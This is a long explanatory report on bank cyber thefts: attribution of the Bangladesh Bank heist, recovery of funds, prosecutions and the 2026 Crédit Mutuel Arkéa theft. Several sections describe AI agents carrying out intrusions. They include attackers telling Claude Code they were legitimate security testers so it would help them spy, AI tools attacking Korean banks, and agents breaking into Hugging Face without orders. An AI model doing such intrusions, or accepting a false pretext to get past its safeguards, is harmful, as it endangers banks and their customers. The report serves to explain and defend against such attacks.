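The countries left out could still get some of the benefit. The G7's elements allow members to share the lessons of an exercise with other groups, and the FSB, which includes China and India, could pass them on through its regional groups. An emergency contact list would require even less trust. Every central bank could name an office that answers at any hour, and another central bank could call it twice a year to check that someone picks up. A number in New York that was answered at any hour would have saved Bangladesh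 Bank almost two days in February 2016.

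## How are attackers identified, and why is the answer disputed?

A bank can ask another bank to freeze stolen money without knowing who stole it, but most later steps require identifying the attacker. Governments need to know whom to sanction and prosecutors whom to charge, and a central bank sharing details of an attack wants to avoid sending them to the attacker's own government. Security specialists call identifying the attacker "attribution". It can be technical, legal or political, and many disputes begin when people treat one kind as another.

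| Kind | What it establishes | Who decides | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Which computers, tools and people carried out the attack | Security companies, police, intelligence agencies | A stated level of confidence: low, moderate or high |
| Legal, against a person | Whether a named person committed a crime | Prosecutors and courts | In the US, probable cause to charge and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict |
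| Legal, against a state | Whether the attack counts as that state's act | Other states, or an international court with jurisdiction | No fixed standard; courts want stronger evidence for graver charges |
| Political | Whether a government blames somebody in public | Ministers | Whatever the government thinks will convince |

A US grand jury can indict someone if it finds probable cause, which means reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. It hears only the prosecutors, so an indictment is a serious accusation and not a verdict. When analysts report "moderate confidence", they usually mean that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but that they don't have enough of it, or enough confirmation, for high confidence. The phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability such as 60% or 70%.

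### When a state answers for its hackers

In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission completed a set of articles that set out when a state is responsible for someone's acts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat the main ones as existing law. If a hacker belongs to an organ of the state, such as its army, the state is responsible for what the hacker does in that role, even if the hacker exceeds orders. If the hacker is a private criminal, the state is responsible only if the hacker acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.

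International courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over an armed group to be responsible for its acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for all the acts of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it had financed, trained and armed them, because it did not have "effective control" of the operations in question. A UN war crimes tribunal used a looser test in 1999, under which overall control of an organised group was enough. The International Court of Justice kept to its stricter test in 2007.

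Suppose a government gives a criminal gang hacking tools and shelter in return for a third of the profits. If one of its officers tells the gang to rob a bank in Dhaka, the theft is the government's act, but it probably is not if the gang picks the bank itself. Even then, the government may have broken a separate duty not to knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. The theft would look the same from Dhaka in either case, so investigators would need evidence from inside the relationship between the gang and the government, such as an intercepted order or a defector's account, to know whether the government ordered it.

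Governments also have a political commitment to be careful about blaming other states for attacks. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for state behaviour online. Under one of them, a state that suffers an incident should consider all relevant information, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the scale of the consequences. The group added that evidence that an attack was launched from a country's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to blame that country, and that accusations against states should be substantiated. The General Assembly then called on all states to follow the norms.

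South Korea's experience in 2013 shows why caution about attribution is sensible. In March, malware wiped computers at several South Korean banks and broadcasters. Officials said the next day that they had traced it to an internet address in China. A day later they withdrew the statement because the address belonged to a computer inside NongHyup, one of the banks, and merely matched a Chinese one. In April they blamed North Korea.

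The norm does not specify how much information is enough or who should check it. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that no law obliges a state to publish the evidence behind an accusation, and the United States takes the same view. Both governments argue that publication can reveal how their intelligence agencies work. But when a government withholds its evidence, other countries may have no way to tell whether it followed the norm.

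### The case against North Korea

The best public evidence on who robbed Bangladesh Bank in 2016 is a sworn complaint by FBI agent Shields, which US prosecutors made public in September 2018. It supported charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. Investigators had searched about 1,000 email and social media accounts under some 100 warrants and sent about 85 requests for evidence to other countries, using legal powers that private companies don't have.

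Part of the evidence is shared code. In May 2016 analysts at BAE Systems, a British defence company, found that the malware from Dhaka wiped files with an unusual routine that also appeared in malware from a bank in Vietnam and in tools connected with the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, a US film studio. Shields added that a table of codes the hackers' programs used to imitate the start of an encrypted connection appeared both in malware from bank intrusions and in an early version of WannaCry, the ransomware that hit computers around the world in 2017. The table is stronger evidence than the wiping routine because its contents are arbitrary, so two programmers are unlikely to have invented it independently.

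Shared code is imperfect evidence, because anyone who obtains a program can copy from it. Samples of the Sony malware had circulated since late 2014, so a skilled impostor could have copied from them before the theft in Dhaka.

Such an impostor would have had much more trouble faking the account evidence. The hackers reused email and social media accounts from one attack to the next and opened several of them from the same devices. Shields used these links to connect the job-application emails sent to Bangladesh Bank with accounts used against other victims, and with an alias, Kim Hyon Woo. The alias was linked to accounts that Park used under his own name while working in China for Chosun Expo, which Shields described as a front for North Korean military intelligence. To forge this trail, somebody would have had to plant links in private accounts years before the theft, hoping that the FBI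 would one day get warrants for all of them.

The hackers also connected to some accounts and servers from North Korean internet addresses. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported in 2017 finding one such connection, from January 2016, in the logs of a server that the bank thieves used. An address is usually weak evidence because attackers route their traffic through other people's computers. But North Korea has only about a thousand internet addresses of its own, and outsiders rarely control a machine behind one. Kaspersky still allowed that somebody might have staged the connection.

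In February 2021, US prosecutors made public an indictment that names two more men and describes all three as members of units of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's military intelligence agency. It adds mainly accusations, because an indictment need not set out the evidence. For international law, the most important claim is that the men served in a military agency, because if they did, nobody has to show that the state directed this particular theft.

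### Denials, insiders and a third group

North Korea's foreign ministry said in September 2018 that Park did not exist and that the crimes had nothing to do with the country. Shields's complaint includes photographs of Park, one of them from a résumé that Chosun Expo had sent to a customer, so it is hard to accept that he does not exist. The denial of the crimes cannot be checked in the same way, because North Korea has offered no evidence and no court has heard the case.

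The first forensic investigation produced a more serious rival account. Bloomberg reported in May 2016 that FireEye, a US security company working for Bangladesh Bank, had found traces of three hacking groups in the bank's network. FireEye linked one to Pakistan and one to North Korea, but thought the third, which it could not identify, had stolen the money. If FireEye was right, North Korean malware in the network would prove only that North Koreans had been there. Shields answers much of this objection, because his evidence also covers the preparation of the theft and the software that hid the false orders. Still, the early finding shows that a single clue can mislead when several intruders are in the same poorly protected network.

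Unlike other rival accounts, the theory that insiders helped is compatible with the hackers being North Korean. Bangladeshi investigators suspected officials of helping, and American press reports in 2016 said the FBI did too. An insider could have passed on a password or ignored a warning while the hackers did the rest. Gamblers and bankers in Manila handled the money, but this is also compatible with a North Korean attack because they need not have known who sent it.

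The evidence therefore makes it very unlikely that the thieves were an unconnected criminal gang imitating North Korea. It does not establish whether anybody in Dhaka helped them, who in Pyongyang approved the theft, or how much of the $81 million reached the state. The evidence against Park himself is also weaker than the evidence against the group, because several people can use the same account.

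Analysts also struggle to tell North Korean groups apart. CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* describes one group that its analysts now track as three because they behave differently, even though they share tools and servers. CrowdStrike thinks the sharing probably reflects coordination within North Korean intelligence. Shared code can therefore be good evidence that an attack came from North Korea without showing which unit carried it out. Identifying the country is usually enough for a government deciding whom to blame, but a prosecutor has to name a person.

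### The UN Panel and its replacement

For years the most widely accepted findings on North Korea came from the UN Panel of Experts, which the Security Council created in 2009 to monitor how countries applied its sanctions. The Panel had eight experts, including one each from China and Russia. In August 2019 it reported that it was investigating at least 35 suspected North Korean cyberattacks in 17 countries, including Bangladesh, and that such attacks had brought in up to $2 billion. In March 2024 it estimated that 58 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023 had brought in about $3 billion.

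North Korea called the 2019 findings a fabrication by hostile forces. A better criticism is that the Panel could not compel anybody to give it evidence, so it relied heavily on member states and security companies. When the Panel repeated a finding from Washington, a reader might mistake it for independent confirmation. The Panel did add scrutiny by experts from countries that had no wish to help the United States. Those experts sometimes objected and delayed reports, which made the findings that remained more persuasive.

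Russia ended the arrangement on 28 March 2024 by vetoing a resolution to extend the Panel's mandate for another year. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia argued that the sanctions were out of date and that the Council should review them regularly. Russia also had its own reason to end the mandate: the Panel had been collecting evidence that it was importing North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The mandate expired on 30 April 2024, but the sanctions remain in force.

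In October 2024 eleven countries set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. They are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Its second, in October 2025, covered hacking and North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. The team estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025, more than half of it in the Bybit theft.

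The new team can publish without approval from Russia or China, and its members include the governments with the best intelligence on North Korea. But those governments were already convinced that North Korea was responsible. North Korea's foreign minister called the team unlawful, and Russia and China have no part in its findings and no duty to answer them. The team also doesn't include Bangladesh, India or any other developing country that North Korean hackers have robbed. If a theft like the one from Bangladesh Bank happened now, the victim could no longer take its evidence to a UN panel with members from both sides of the dispute.

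Accusations now come faster. More than two years passed between the theft in Dhaka and the complaint against Park, while the FBI blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft after five days and for the Binance theft after two. Cryptocurrency helps because anyone can follow stolen coins on a public ledger, and investigators recognise wallets and laundering routes from earlier thefts. But a short announcement gives other governments little evidence to assess, so their trust in it depends on the FBI's record.

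### Russian words in Poland

Attackers also plant false clues. In early 2017 Polish banks found malware that had reached them through their regulator's website. Some of its commands were in Russian, spelled in Latin letters. BAE Systems found that the Russian contained mistakes no native speaker would make, including odd verb forms and spellings that seemed to come from an online translator. Other evidence linked the malware to the group that had robbed Bangladesh Bank. The attackers had apparently hoped that investigators would blame Russian criminals, who had robbed many banks.

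In 2018, somebody framed the same North Korean bank thieves for an attack that disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of the file used in the attack, a record of the software used to build the program, exactly matched a sample of the group's malware. Kaspersky showed that this record did not fit the rest of the file, because somebody had copied it in. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and others.

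Investigators caught both forgeries because the forgers made mistakes. Nobody knows how many better forgeries they have missed, so these two cases cannot show that false clues usually fail. The cases do suggest giving more weight to traces an attacker would not expect anyone to see, such as a recovery address on an old email account, than to those in plain view.

### Bank Sepah

On 17 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a group called Predatory Sparrow announced that it had destroyed the data of Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank with close ties to the armed forces. Customers had trouble reaching their accounts. The next day the group attacked Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and moved about $90 million to addresses from which almost certainly nobody can spend it, which suggests that the group was not after money.

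Journalists and researchers often link Predatory Sparrow to Israel because of the group's skill, its choice of targets and reports in the Israeli press. Israel has not acknowledged any connection. No public evidence comes close to meeting the legal standard for state responsibility, since sharing an enemy with a state does not show that the group acted on its instructions. The group's claim was at least partly true, because the disruption was real and anyone could see the transfers from Nobitex, but the name Predatory Sparrow does not identify a person or a country.

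The G7's financial authorities have rehearsed for attacks on their own systems. If a hostile government wiped a bank's records in a G7 country, they might well want to call the attack unacceptable, but Iran would then ask why they had not said the same about the attack on Bank Sepah. Governments seldom apply the same standard to their friends, though their public accusations would persuade more countries if they did.

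### What AI does to the clues

Much technical attribution depends on attackers' habits. Programmers reuse their own code, work office hours in their own time zone and make mistakes typical of their first language. An AI agent works at any hour and writes fluent Russian or Bengali. It can also quickly reproduce a distinctive routine from a published sample, which used to require a skilled programmer. Copied code is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2016.

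Public tools are even less useful for identifying attackers. Anybody could download the Chinese program ARTEX until October, so when investigators found it in the South Korean attacks of autumn 2026, they learned very little about where its user lived.

Skill has also become a weaker clue to an attacker's identity. Analysts used to suspect a state when intruders showed patience and technical range, since few criminals could manage either. In Moon (2026), *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, Adam Meyers, who runs the CrowdStrike team that investigated the Korean attacks, describes the attacker as inexperienced and says AI made "all of" the work possible. The AI tools found the flaws in websites and carried out the attacks on the databases behind them.

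Older methods of identifying attackers still work in some cases. Check Point Research (2026) linked a phishing campaign against software developers to Konni, a group aligned with North Korea, even though AI had written the backdoor the attackers used. Attackers still choose how an AI-written program reaches its victim and which server it reports to, and those choices can help identify them.

AI use can also create new evidence. An AI agent keeps a history of its instructions, what it tried and what it found, because it needs that history to continue the work. Copies may remain on the attacker's computer and on the servers of the company that runs the model. But attackers can avoid leaving a copy with a company by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Genians, a South Korean security company, has found signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean group, has experimented with such local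 models.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without orders from any state or criminal. Investigators who found a similar intrusion at a bank would probably start by looking for a thief or a hostile government, though neither would be involved.

### A résumé from Guangdong

CrowdStrike published its findings on the Korean attacks on 7 October 2026, a week after the first leak came to light. The title of its report, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), is more cautious than most of the headlines that followed. CrowdStrike's analysts had traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of AI sessions. The attacker had left folders open to anybody on the internet, according to *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that summarises an article on the news site BleepingComputer.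 The folders contained session histories from Claude Code and configuration files for ARTEX.

In one session the attacker had asked for a security researcher's résumé that presented the hacking results as professional achievements. The request included initials, a Telegram account, an age of 26, a degree from South China University of Technology and a home in Maoming, in Guangdong province. The Telegram name was useful because, according to the Korean-language article *금융권 해킹 범인, 중국 거주 26세 추정…AI에 입력한 개인정보가 단서* (서, 2026), it also appeared in a session about flaws in a marketplace for digital gifts on Telegram and in traces of an attack on a Chinese payment platform.

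CrowdStrike's conclusions do not all have the same strength:

| Conclusion | How sure |
|---|---|
| The recovered records belong to the attacks on Korean firms | High confidence, according to BleepingComputer, because the targets match |
| The attacker speaks Chinese and probably wanted money | "Moderate confidence" |
| The details in the résumé are the attacker's own | "Likely", but not enough to identify anybody definitively |

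The first two pieces of evidence that the attacker speaks Chinese are the Chinese-language prompts and the choice of a Chinese tool. The prompts are much stronger evidence, because people tend to type in their own language when they believe nobody is watching. The motive is less clear. According to BleepingComputer's account, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, the records showed no specific plan to make money. An attacker who asks for a résumé may have wanted a job or a reputation more than cash.

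The résumé fits a careless young hacker who wanted to build a career on the crime, but it may not be truthful. Lee reported that the attacker first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19, and later an age of 26. The résumé might also have been for somebody else, or for an invented person. North Korean IT workers often apply for jobs under false identities, and a false Chinese résumé could be useful to them, though nothing public connects them to this case. If the same person attacked the Chinese payment platform, that is evidence against a hacker working for the Chinese state, which has little reason to rob its own payment companies.

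The attribution also covers only the activity in those records, from late September to early October. Korean firms kept reporting leaks into November. Some of those leaks may have come from earlier intrusions that the firms found late, and others from new attacks by people who had read about the first ones and downloaded the same tool.

### What the Korean authorities have found

South Korean police opened their inquiry on 1 October. They obtained CrowdStrike's information about the suspect and treated it as a lead, according to *경찰 "금융기관 해킹 수사 매일 진척"…중국인 공격자설도 추적*, a Korean-language report by 김 (2026). Police told the reporter that they were making progress every day but would give no details that might help the suspect. Most of the 28 internet addresses they had connected with the attacks had served only to hide the attacker's real location. They were still considering whether the attacker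 was one person or an organised group.

On 9 October the police expanded the team from 28 to 43, adding specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation, as 서 (2026) reported in *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대…국제공조 수사 본격화*. They were also trying, with foreign help, to block the servers behind the attacks.

It was also unclear which agency should investigate. A new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency had opened on 2 October, during the attacks, with the power to take over serious cases from the police. Whether this case qualified depended partly on whether the breached systems legally counted as "electronic financial infrastructure", so the police asked the financial regulator for a ruling. The new agency declined the case, and on 23 October the police said they would go on pursuing the suspect to the end (서울신문's *금융권 해킹, 경찰이 계속 수사…“피의자 끝까지 추적”* (2026)). By then they had not publicly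 named anyone and had neither confirmed nor rejected CrowdStrike's account. The police say the uncertainty caused no delay, but a foreign central bank that wanted to help would still have had to find out which agency to contact.

Attackers usually go unidentified. The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) reports figures that an opposition lawmaker, Song Eon-seok, obtained from the financial supervisor. South Korean financial firms had reported 18 attacks of suspected foreign origin between the start of 2024 and 8 October 2026, and 16 of them remained unattributed. For 13 of the 16, investigators had an overseas internet address, in countries including China, the United States, Bulgaria and Vietnam. Such an address shows the location of the last computer in the chain, not the location of the attacker. For the other three, investigators did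 not know even the last computer's location.

The two attackers identified were both ransomware groups. Gunra attacked Seoul Guarantee Insurance in July 2025, and INC Ransom attacked Baro Savings Bank in April 2026. Ransomware groups usually identify themselves because they want the victim to pay them. So the success rate for identifying attackers who try to stay hidden may have been zero, and even in these two cases the authorities had only a gang's name, not a person's.

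### AI developers as accusers

A company that runs an AI model can see things that no bank or police force can, such as the attacker's instructions, payment details and working hours. Anthropic used this access in November 2025 to report that a group had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, and had got into a few of them. It said with "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a security company and were carrying out legitimate tests. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions in each campaign.

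Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise and no evidence for the link to the Chinese state. China rejected the accusation. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had first said that the AI made thousands of requests per second, to say that it made thousands in total, often several per second.

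Doubts that AI could do most of the work in an intrusion look weak after the Korean attacks and the break-in at Hugging Face. The attackers relied mostly on common public tools and may have left few distinctive files, which would help explain the lack of indicators. But nothing that has happened since supports the claim about the Chinese state, which still rests on evidence that only Anthropic and the authorities it informed have seen.

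Admitting that spies had used its product was embarrassing for Anthropic, but the story also advertised the product's power. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has lobbied for tighter US controls on selling them chips. Security companies such as CrowdStrike have similar conflicts of interest, but they have had two decades to build a record that outsiders can compare with later indictments and with other companies' findings. AI developers have barely started to build one, and their findings are harder to check against one another because each developer sees only its own customers.

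Even an AI developer's records can be incomplete. CrowdStrike thought the Korean attacker had probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, so DeepSeek may have seen only the reseller's account. Some of the Claude Code sessions ran on other companies' models, which could have left Anthropic with little or no record of them. Korean police would have needed help from companies in at least two countries to reconstruct the whole attack from company records, and China would have had to approve some of that help.

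For payments, it would make sense to separate the warning from the accusation. A developer that sees an agent working its way towards a bank's payment system should immediately tell the bank which account and which flaw are involved, because the bank can act on that without knowing who is behind the attack. The claim about a foreign government can wait until someone outside the company has examined the records. In 2017 researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, proposed an international consortium of technical experts, without government members, to investigate major attacks and publish its evidence, but nobody has built it. A smaller version for finance could start with a few trusted examiners who read a developer's logs in confidence and state publicly how far the evidence supports the accusation. They would be most useful if some came from countries that doubt American findings, as the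 Russian and Chinese members of the UN Panel did.

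## Can the money be recovered and the attackers punished?

A victim can start recovering stolen money before anyone knows who took it. The bank or cryptocurrency company that received the money has to freeze it before it is moved again, usually within a few hours or days. Punishing the attackers takes years and depends mostly on where the suspects live.

### The first hours

The victim normally begins with a recall message. Recalls used to travel one bank at a time, and each bank had to find the payment in its own records before forwarding the request. Payment orders on Swift now carry the same reference number along the whole chain, and Swift's stop-and-recall service uses it. The victim sends one request, Swift's tracker locates the payment, and the network stops it from going further.

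That helps only while the payment is in transit, and most Swift payments reach the receiving bank within ten minutes. After that, the victim has to persuade the receiving bank to hold the money, and its lawyers will want stronger grounds than a message from a foreign bank.

Police can sometimes stop a stolen payment after it has gone abroad. Interpol, which links the police forces of 196 countries, has run a stop-payment channel called I-GRIP (Global Rapid Intervention of Payments) since 2022. A victim's police force sends the details of a transfer through Interpol to the country that received it. The authorities there ask the bank to hold the money, since Interpol cannot freeze it. In July 2024 a commodity company in Singapore paid $42.3 million into a fake supplier's bank account in Timor-Leste and noticed only four days later. The authorities found $39 million still in the account, and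 arrests in Timor-Leste led to the recovery of about $2 million more.

The thieves in that case had left the money in place, and victims cannot count on that. The FBI publishes the clearest official recovery rate. In 2024 its Recovery Asset Team asked banks to hold the proceeds of 3,020 frauds worth $848 million, and the banks froze $562 million, or 66%, down from 71% in 2023. But the team can only act on frauds that victims report quickly, and in most cases the money was still inside the United States. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, about 30 times what the banks froze.

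The FBI's procedure for transfers abroad generally covers payments of at least $50,000 sent within the past 72 hours. Under that rule, Bangladesh Bank would have had about 35 hours left when its staff discovered the theft on a Saturday in February 2016. Its warning reached New York the following Monday, about 12 hours after the deadline would have passed.

Cryptocurrency firms can freeze some coins but not others. Tether and Circle issue stablecoins, tokens that each company promises to exchange for a dollar, and both can block the tokens at a particular address. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer to block them, although an exchange can freeze any coins that a customer deposits with it. Thieves therefore quickly swap stablecoins for ether. Two months after the February 2025 theft from Bybit, the exchange's chief executive said that investigators could still trace about 69% of the money, but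 that less than 4% was frozen.

Money stolen through instant payments may still be recoverable if one authority can see every account. Brazilian newspapers reported that the central bank and others blocked about 589 million of the 710 million reais that thieves moved through the supplier Sinqia in 2025. The central bank runs Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, so it can require the banks on it to block suspect money, but no authority has that power over a payment that crosses a border.

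Among the Swift thefts, the largest recoveries came from banks that still had the money when the request arrived, as in the African bank's case. Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan said soon after the 2017 theft that it expected to lose less than $500,000 of the $60 million sent out.

### What came back from Manila

Bangladesh Bank recovered about $15 million of the $81 million that reached Manila, or 18%. With the $20 million from Sri Lanka, it got back roughly a third of what the New York Fed had paid out.

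Almost all of the $15 million came from Kim Wong, a businessman who brought high-spending gamblers to Manila's casinos. He told the Philippine Senate that he had received part of the money and did not know where it came from. He handed $4.63 million and 488 million pesos to the authorities. In September 2016 a Manila court ordered the money returned to Bangladesh, and the country's ambassador collected it that November.

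The casinos were a much poorer source of recovered money. Even all the chips that Solaire seized from the gamblers would have covered less than 3% of the loss. A casino that unknowingly accepted stolen money in exchange for chips can argue that it now owns the money. Many legal systems protect people who receive money honestly in return for something, because otherwise nobody could safely accept a banknote. The thieves could therefore put the money beyond the victim's reach by losing bets.

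The Philippine central bank fined RCBC a billion pesos, about $21 million, in August 2016. The fine went to the Philippine state and was larger than the amount the country returned to Bangladesh.

Bangladesh Bank sued RCBC, the casinos and others in federal court in New York in January 2019. The New York Fed promised technical help with the case. Bangladesh Bank argued that the defendants had conspired to violate the US racketeering law. In 2020 Judge Schofield dismissed that claim and left the remaining state-law claims to the state courts. Bangladesh Bank refiled there two months later.

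The state court had to decide whether New York was the right place to sue a Manila bank over accounts it held there. In 2022 it dismissed the claims against the companies behind the Solaire and Midas casinos because their connection with New York was too weak. In January 2023 it refused to dismiss the case against RCBC, which had received the stolen dollars through its accounts at New York correspondent banks. An appeals court dismissed some claims in 2024 and let others continue.

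RCBC says that outsiders carried out the theft and that Bangladesh Bank is trying to shift the blame for its own negligence. In 2019, RCBC sued Bangladesh Bank for defamation in the Philippines and asked for 100 million pesos. A New York jury could find RCBC's staff at fault and still ask why Bangladesh Bank left its Swift system so exposed.

Bangladesh then tried its own courts. In September 2025 its police announced that a Dhaka court had used the country's money laundering law to order the confiscation of $81 million held at RCBC. RCBC replied that it had not been a party to the proceedings and that the court had no authority over it. The order is hard to enforce because RCBC no longer holds the stolen dollars, so Bangladesh would in effect be claiming their value from the bank's own money. Also, only Philippine courts can enforce an order against a bank in Manila, presumably after hearing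 RCBC's objections.

The amount is also odd, since $15 million of the $81 million had already been returned to Dhaka. In February 2026, ten years after the theft, about $66 million was still missing. Bangladesh's criminal inquiry had been open for almost as long, and by 2025 its investigators had postponed their report to the court more than 80 times.

US agents recovered most of the bitcoins stolen in another 2016 theft. In August that year Ilya Lichtenstein hacked the exchange Bitfinex and took about 120,000 bitcoins, then worth some $72 million. Most of them stayed in a wallet that anyone could watch on the public ledger, whereas nobody can trace the pesos that left Philrem in cash that way. In February 2022 the agents found the wallet's keys in Lichtenstein's online storage account and seized 94,000 bitcoins, by then worth $3.6 billion.

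### Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, November 2026

Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, a French cooperative banking group, announced on 4 November 2026 that thieves had made fraudulent transfers from its own account. Its customers lost nothing. Arkéa put the loss at around €100 million ($112 million), according to Gulf News' *French bank says cyberattack stole around $100m* (2026). That is slightly more than the New York Fed paid out of Bangladesh Bank's account.

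The fullest account comes from the group's president, Julien Carmona, whose interview with the news agency AFP appears in MoneyVox's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa* (2026). On 27 October, Arkéa found signs that somebody had broken into a supplier's systems, cut its connection to them, and reported the intrusion to the authorities. Carmona said nothing at that point showed that the intruders had taken anything they could use to get into Arkéa. They apparently had, because the transfers began on Sunday 1 November, five days after Arkéa cut the connection.

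The thieves generated false account numbers in the format of Fortuneo, Arkéa's online bank, and used them to trigger payments out of the group's own account. The numbers may have made the orders look like ordinary customers' transfers. Some French media had reported that the thieves got in through Fortuneo. Arkéa denied this and said the thieves had reached the group directly through a service provider's platform, according to Martin (2026) in *French bank confirms cyber heist*.

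Carmona also made clear that the thieves moved the money out through instant payments, which he said go through fewer checks than ordinary transfers. EU rules require instant payments in euros to arrive within ten seconds at any hour, so a bank has almost no time to check one. Until October 2025, the European scheme for these payments capped each one at €100,000, so a thief would have needed at least 1,000 payments to take €100 million. Banks can still set their own limits.

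The money went to accounts at other European banks, and from there to cryptocurrency platforms. The accounts were real ones that the fraudsters had opened, which is why Carmona thinks they had planned the theft long in advance. In Manila, too, the false accounts were ready months before that theft.

On Monday 2 November, ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces cryptocurrency, wrote on Telegram that an unnamed European entity had lost $106 million, and raised the figure to $133 million the next day. Muncaster (2026), in *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa Targeted in Reported $133m Heist*, quotes ZachXBT's description of the thief "aggressively swapping USDC for ETH". USDC is a stablecoin that its issuer, Circle, can freeze, and ETH is ether. The thief also converted some of the money into Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom and how much.

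The two totals are not far apart. Arkéa would not confirm the $133 million figure but accepted its order of magnitude. Euronews' *French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa reports cyberattack, says customers face no losses* (2026) converts that figure to €118 million. ZachXBT worked from withdrawals and transactions on exchanges, a method that can easily count the same money twice or include somebody else's.

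| | Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the theft | None that staff noticed | Supplier's breach, 27 October |
| First false order | Thursday 4 February, 8:55 pm | Sunday 1 November |
| First outside sign of trouble | New York Fed's query, 7 hours later | ZachXBT's post, Monday 2 November |
| Bank discovers the theft | Saturday, after about 40 hours | Tuesday morning, after roughly 30 to 60 hours |
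| Where the money was by then | About $58 million still at RCBC | Partly in cryptocurrency and moving |
| Public learns of it | After 25 days | ZachXBT's post, the next day; the bank's statement, after 3 days |
| Money stopped | $68,335 in the false accounts | "Some" of it, amount not published |

Arkéa told customers that its security systems had spotted the suspicious activity "very quickly". *Julien Carmona Says Bank Cyber Attack Drained €100 Million* (Shaw, 2026), a short news report, dates the discovery to Tuesday, which does not fit that description well. If that date is right, Arkéa took about as long to notice a theft in 2026 as Bangladesh Bank did with a broken printer. After discovering the theft, Arkéa blocked outside access, disconnected from the interbank payment system, deleted the false accounts and changed its credentials. Disconnecting stopped the losses at once but interrupted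 the bank's own payments.

The thieves in Manila had to leave most of their money in a closed bank over a long weekend. The Arkéa thieves were able to exchange theirs within a day or so, on a Sunday and a Monday, because instant payment systems and cryptocurrency exchanges operate around the clock.

ZachXBT accused the unnamed victim of a cover-up and said that the lack of disclosure had let more than $30 million escape that European police could have frozen. That is partly unfair if Arkéa knew nothing of the theft until Tuesday. Arkéa may also have warned exchanges and police privately before its statement on Wednesday, but it has not published the times of its calls. Still, the accusation has some basis, because an exchange has no reason to hold €2 million that a new customer transfers from a European bank unless somebody says the money is stolen.

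Legal measures were available but slower. A court in one EU country can send a freezing order to another, which in urgent cases has 48 hours to recognise it and another 48 to carry it out. A newer directive requires member states to let their asset recovery offices freeze property for up to seven days when it is about to disappear. Member states had until 23 November 2026, three weeks after the theft, to put the directive into national law.

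French authorities have opened an investigation, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa* (2026). By mid-November nobody had claimed responsibility for the theft. ZachXBT ruled out the Lazarus Group, the usual name for North Korea's bank thieves. Carmona said a well-organised criminal group had "very probably" used advanced AI, but as Shaw notes, the bank had offered no evidence of that. A patient gang could have reached the supplier, stolen the access and prepared the accounts without AI.

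Carmona told AFP that Arkéa was the first French bank and, he believed, the first European one to suffer a successful attack of this kind. The bank in Malta was attacked earlier, in 2019, although it lost far less. Arkéa can afford its loss, which is about 1% of its capital or one quarter's profit. A bank with a tenth of its capital might not have survived the same attack.

### Who went to prison

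Courts have mostly convicted the people who handled the money. In January 2019 a Philippine court found Maia Deguito, who managed RCBC's Jupiter Street branch, guilty on eight counts of money laundering. It sentenced her to 32 to 56 years in prison and fined her $109 million, more than the branch had received from New York. Deguito called herself a pawn in something much larger, but the Court of Appeals upheld her conviction in 2023. She is the only person known to have been convicted in Manila, though it seems unlikely that a branch manager was the most important person there to have helped the thieves.

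Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian and US citizen, organised accounts and cash withdrawals for several groups of thieves, including the hackers who robbed the bank in Malta. He pleaded guilty in the United States, and in September 2021 a judge sentenced him to 11 years and eight months in prison and ordered him to repay more than $30 million. Ramon Abbas, a Nigerian known on Instagram as Hushpuppi, was one of his partners in the Maltese theft. Police arrested Abbas in Dubai in 2020, and a US court sentenced him to just over 11 years in prison.

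Nobody has arrested Jon Chang Hyok, Kim Il or Park Jin Hyok, the three North Koreans in the US indictment. North Korea has no extradition treaty with the United States, so they are probably safe from arrest as long as they stay at home or in another country that will not hand them over. The charges limit where they can travel and put evidence on record that other governments can use for sanctions.

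North Korean suspects who are abroad can sometimes be brought to trial. In March 2021 Malaysia extradited Mun Chol Myong, a businessman whom US prosecutors accused of laundering money through American banks to buy luxury goods for North Korea. He was the first North Korean extradited to the United States. North Korea cut off diplomatic relations with Malaysia in response, and few governments would accept that for the sake of a bank in another country.

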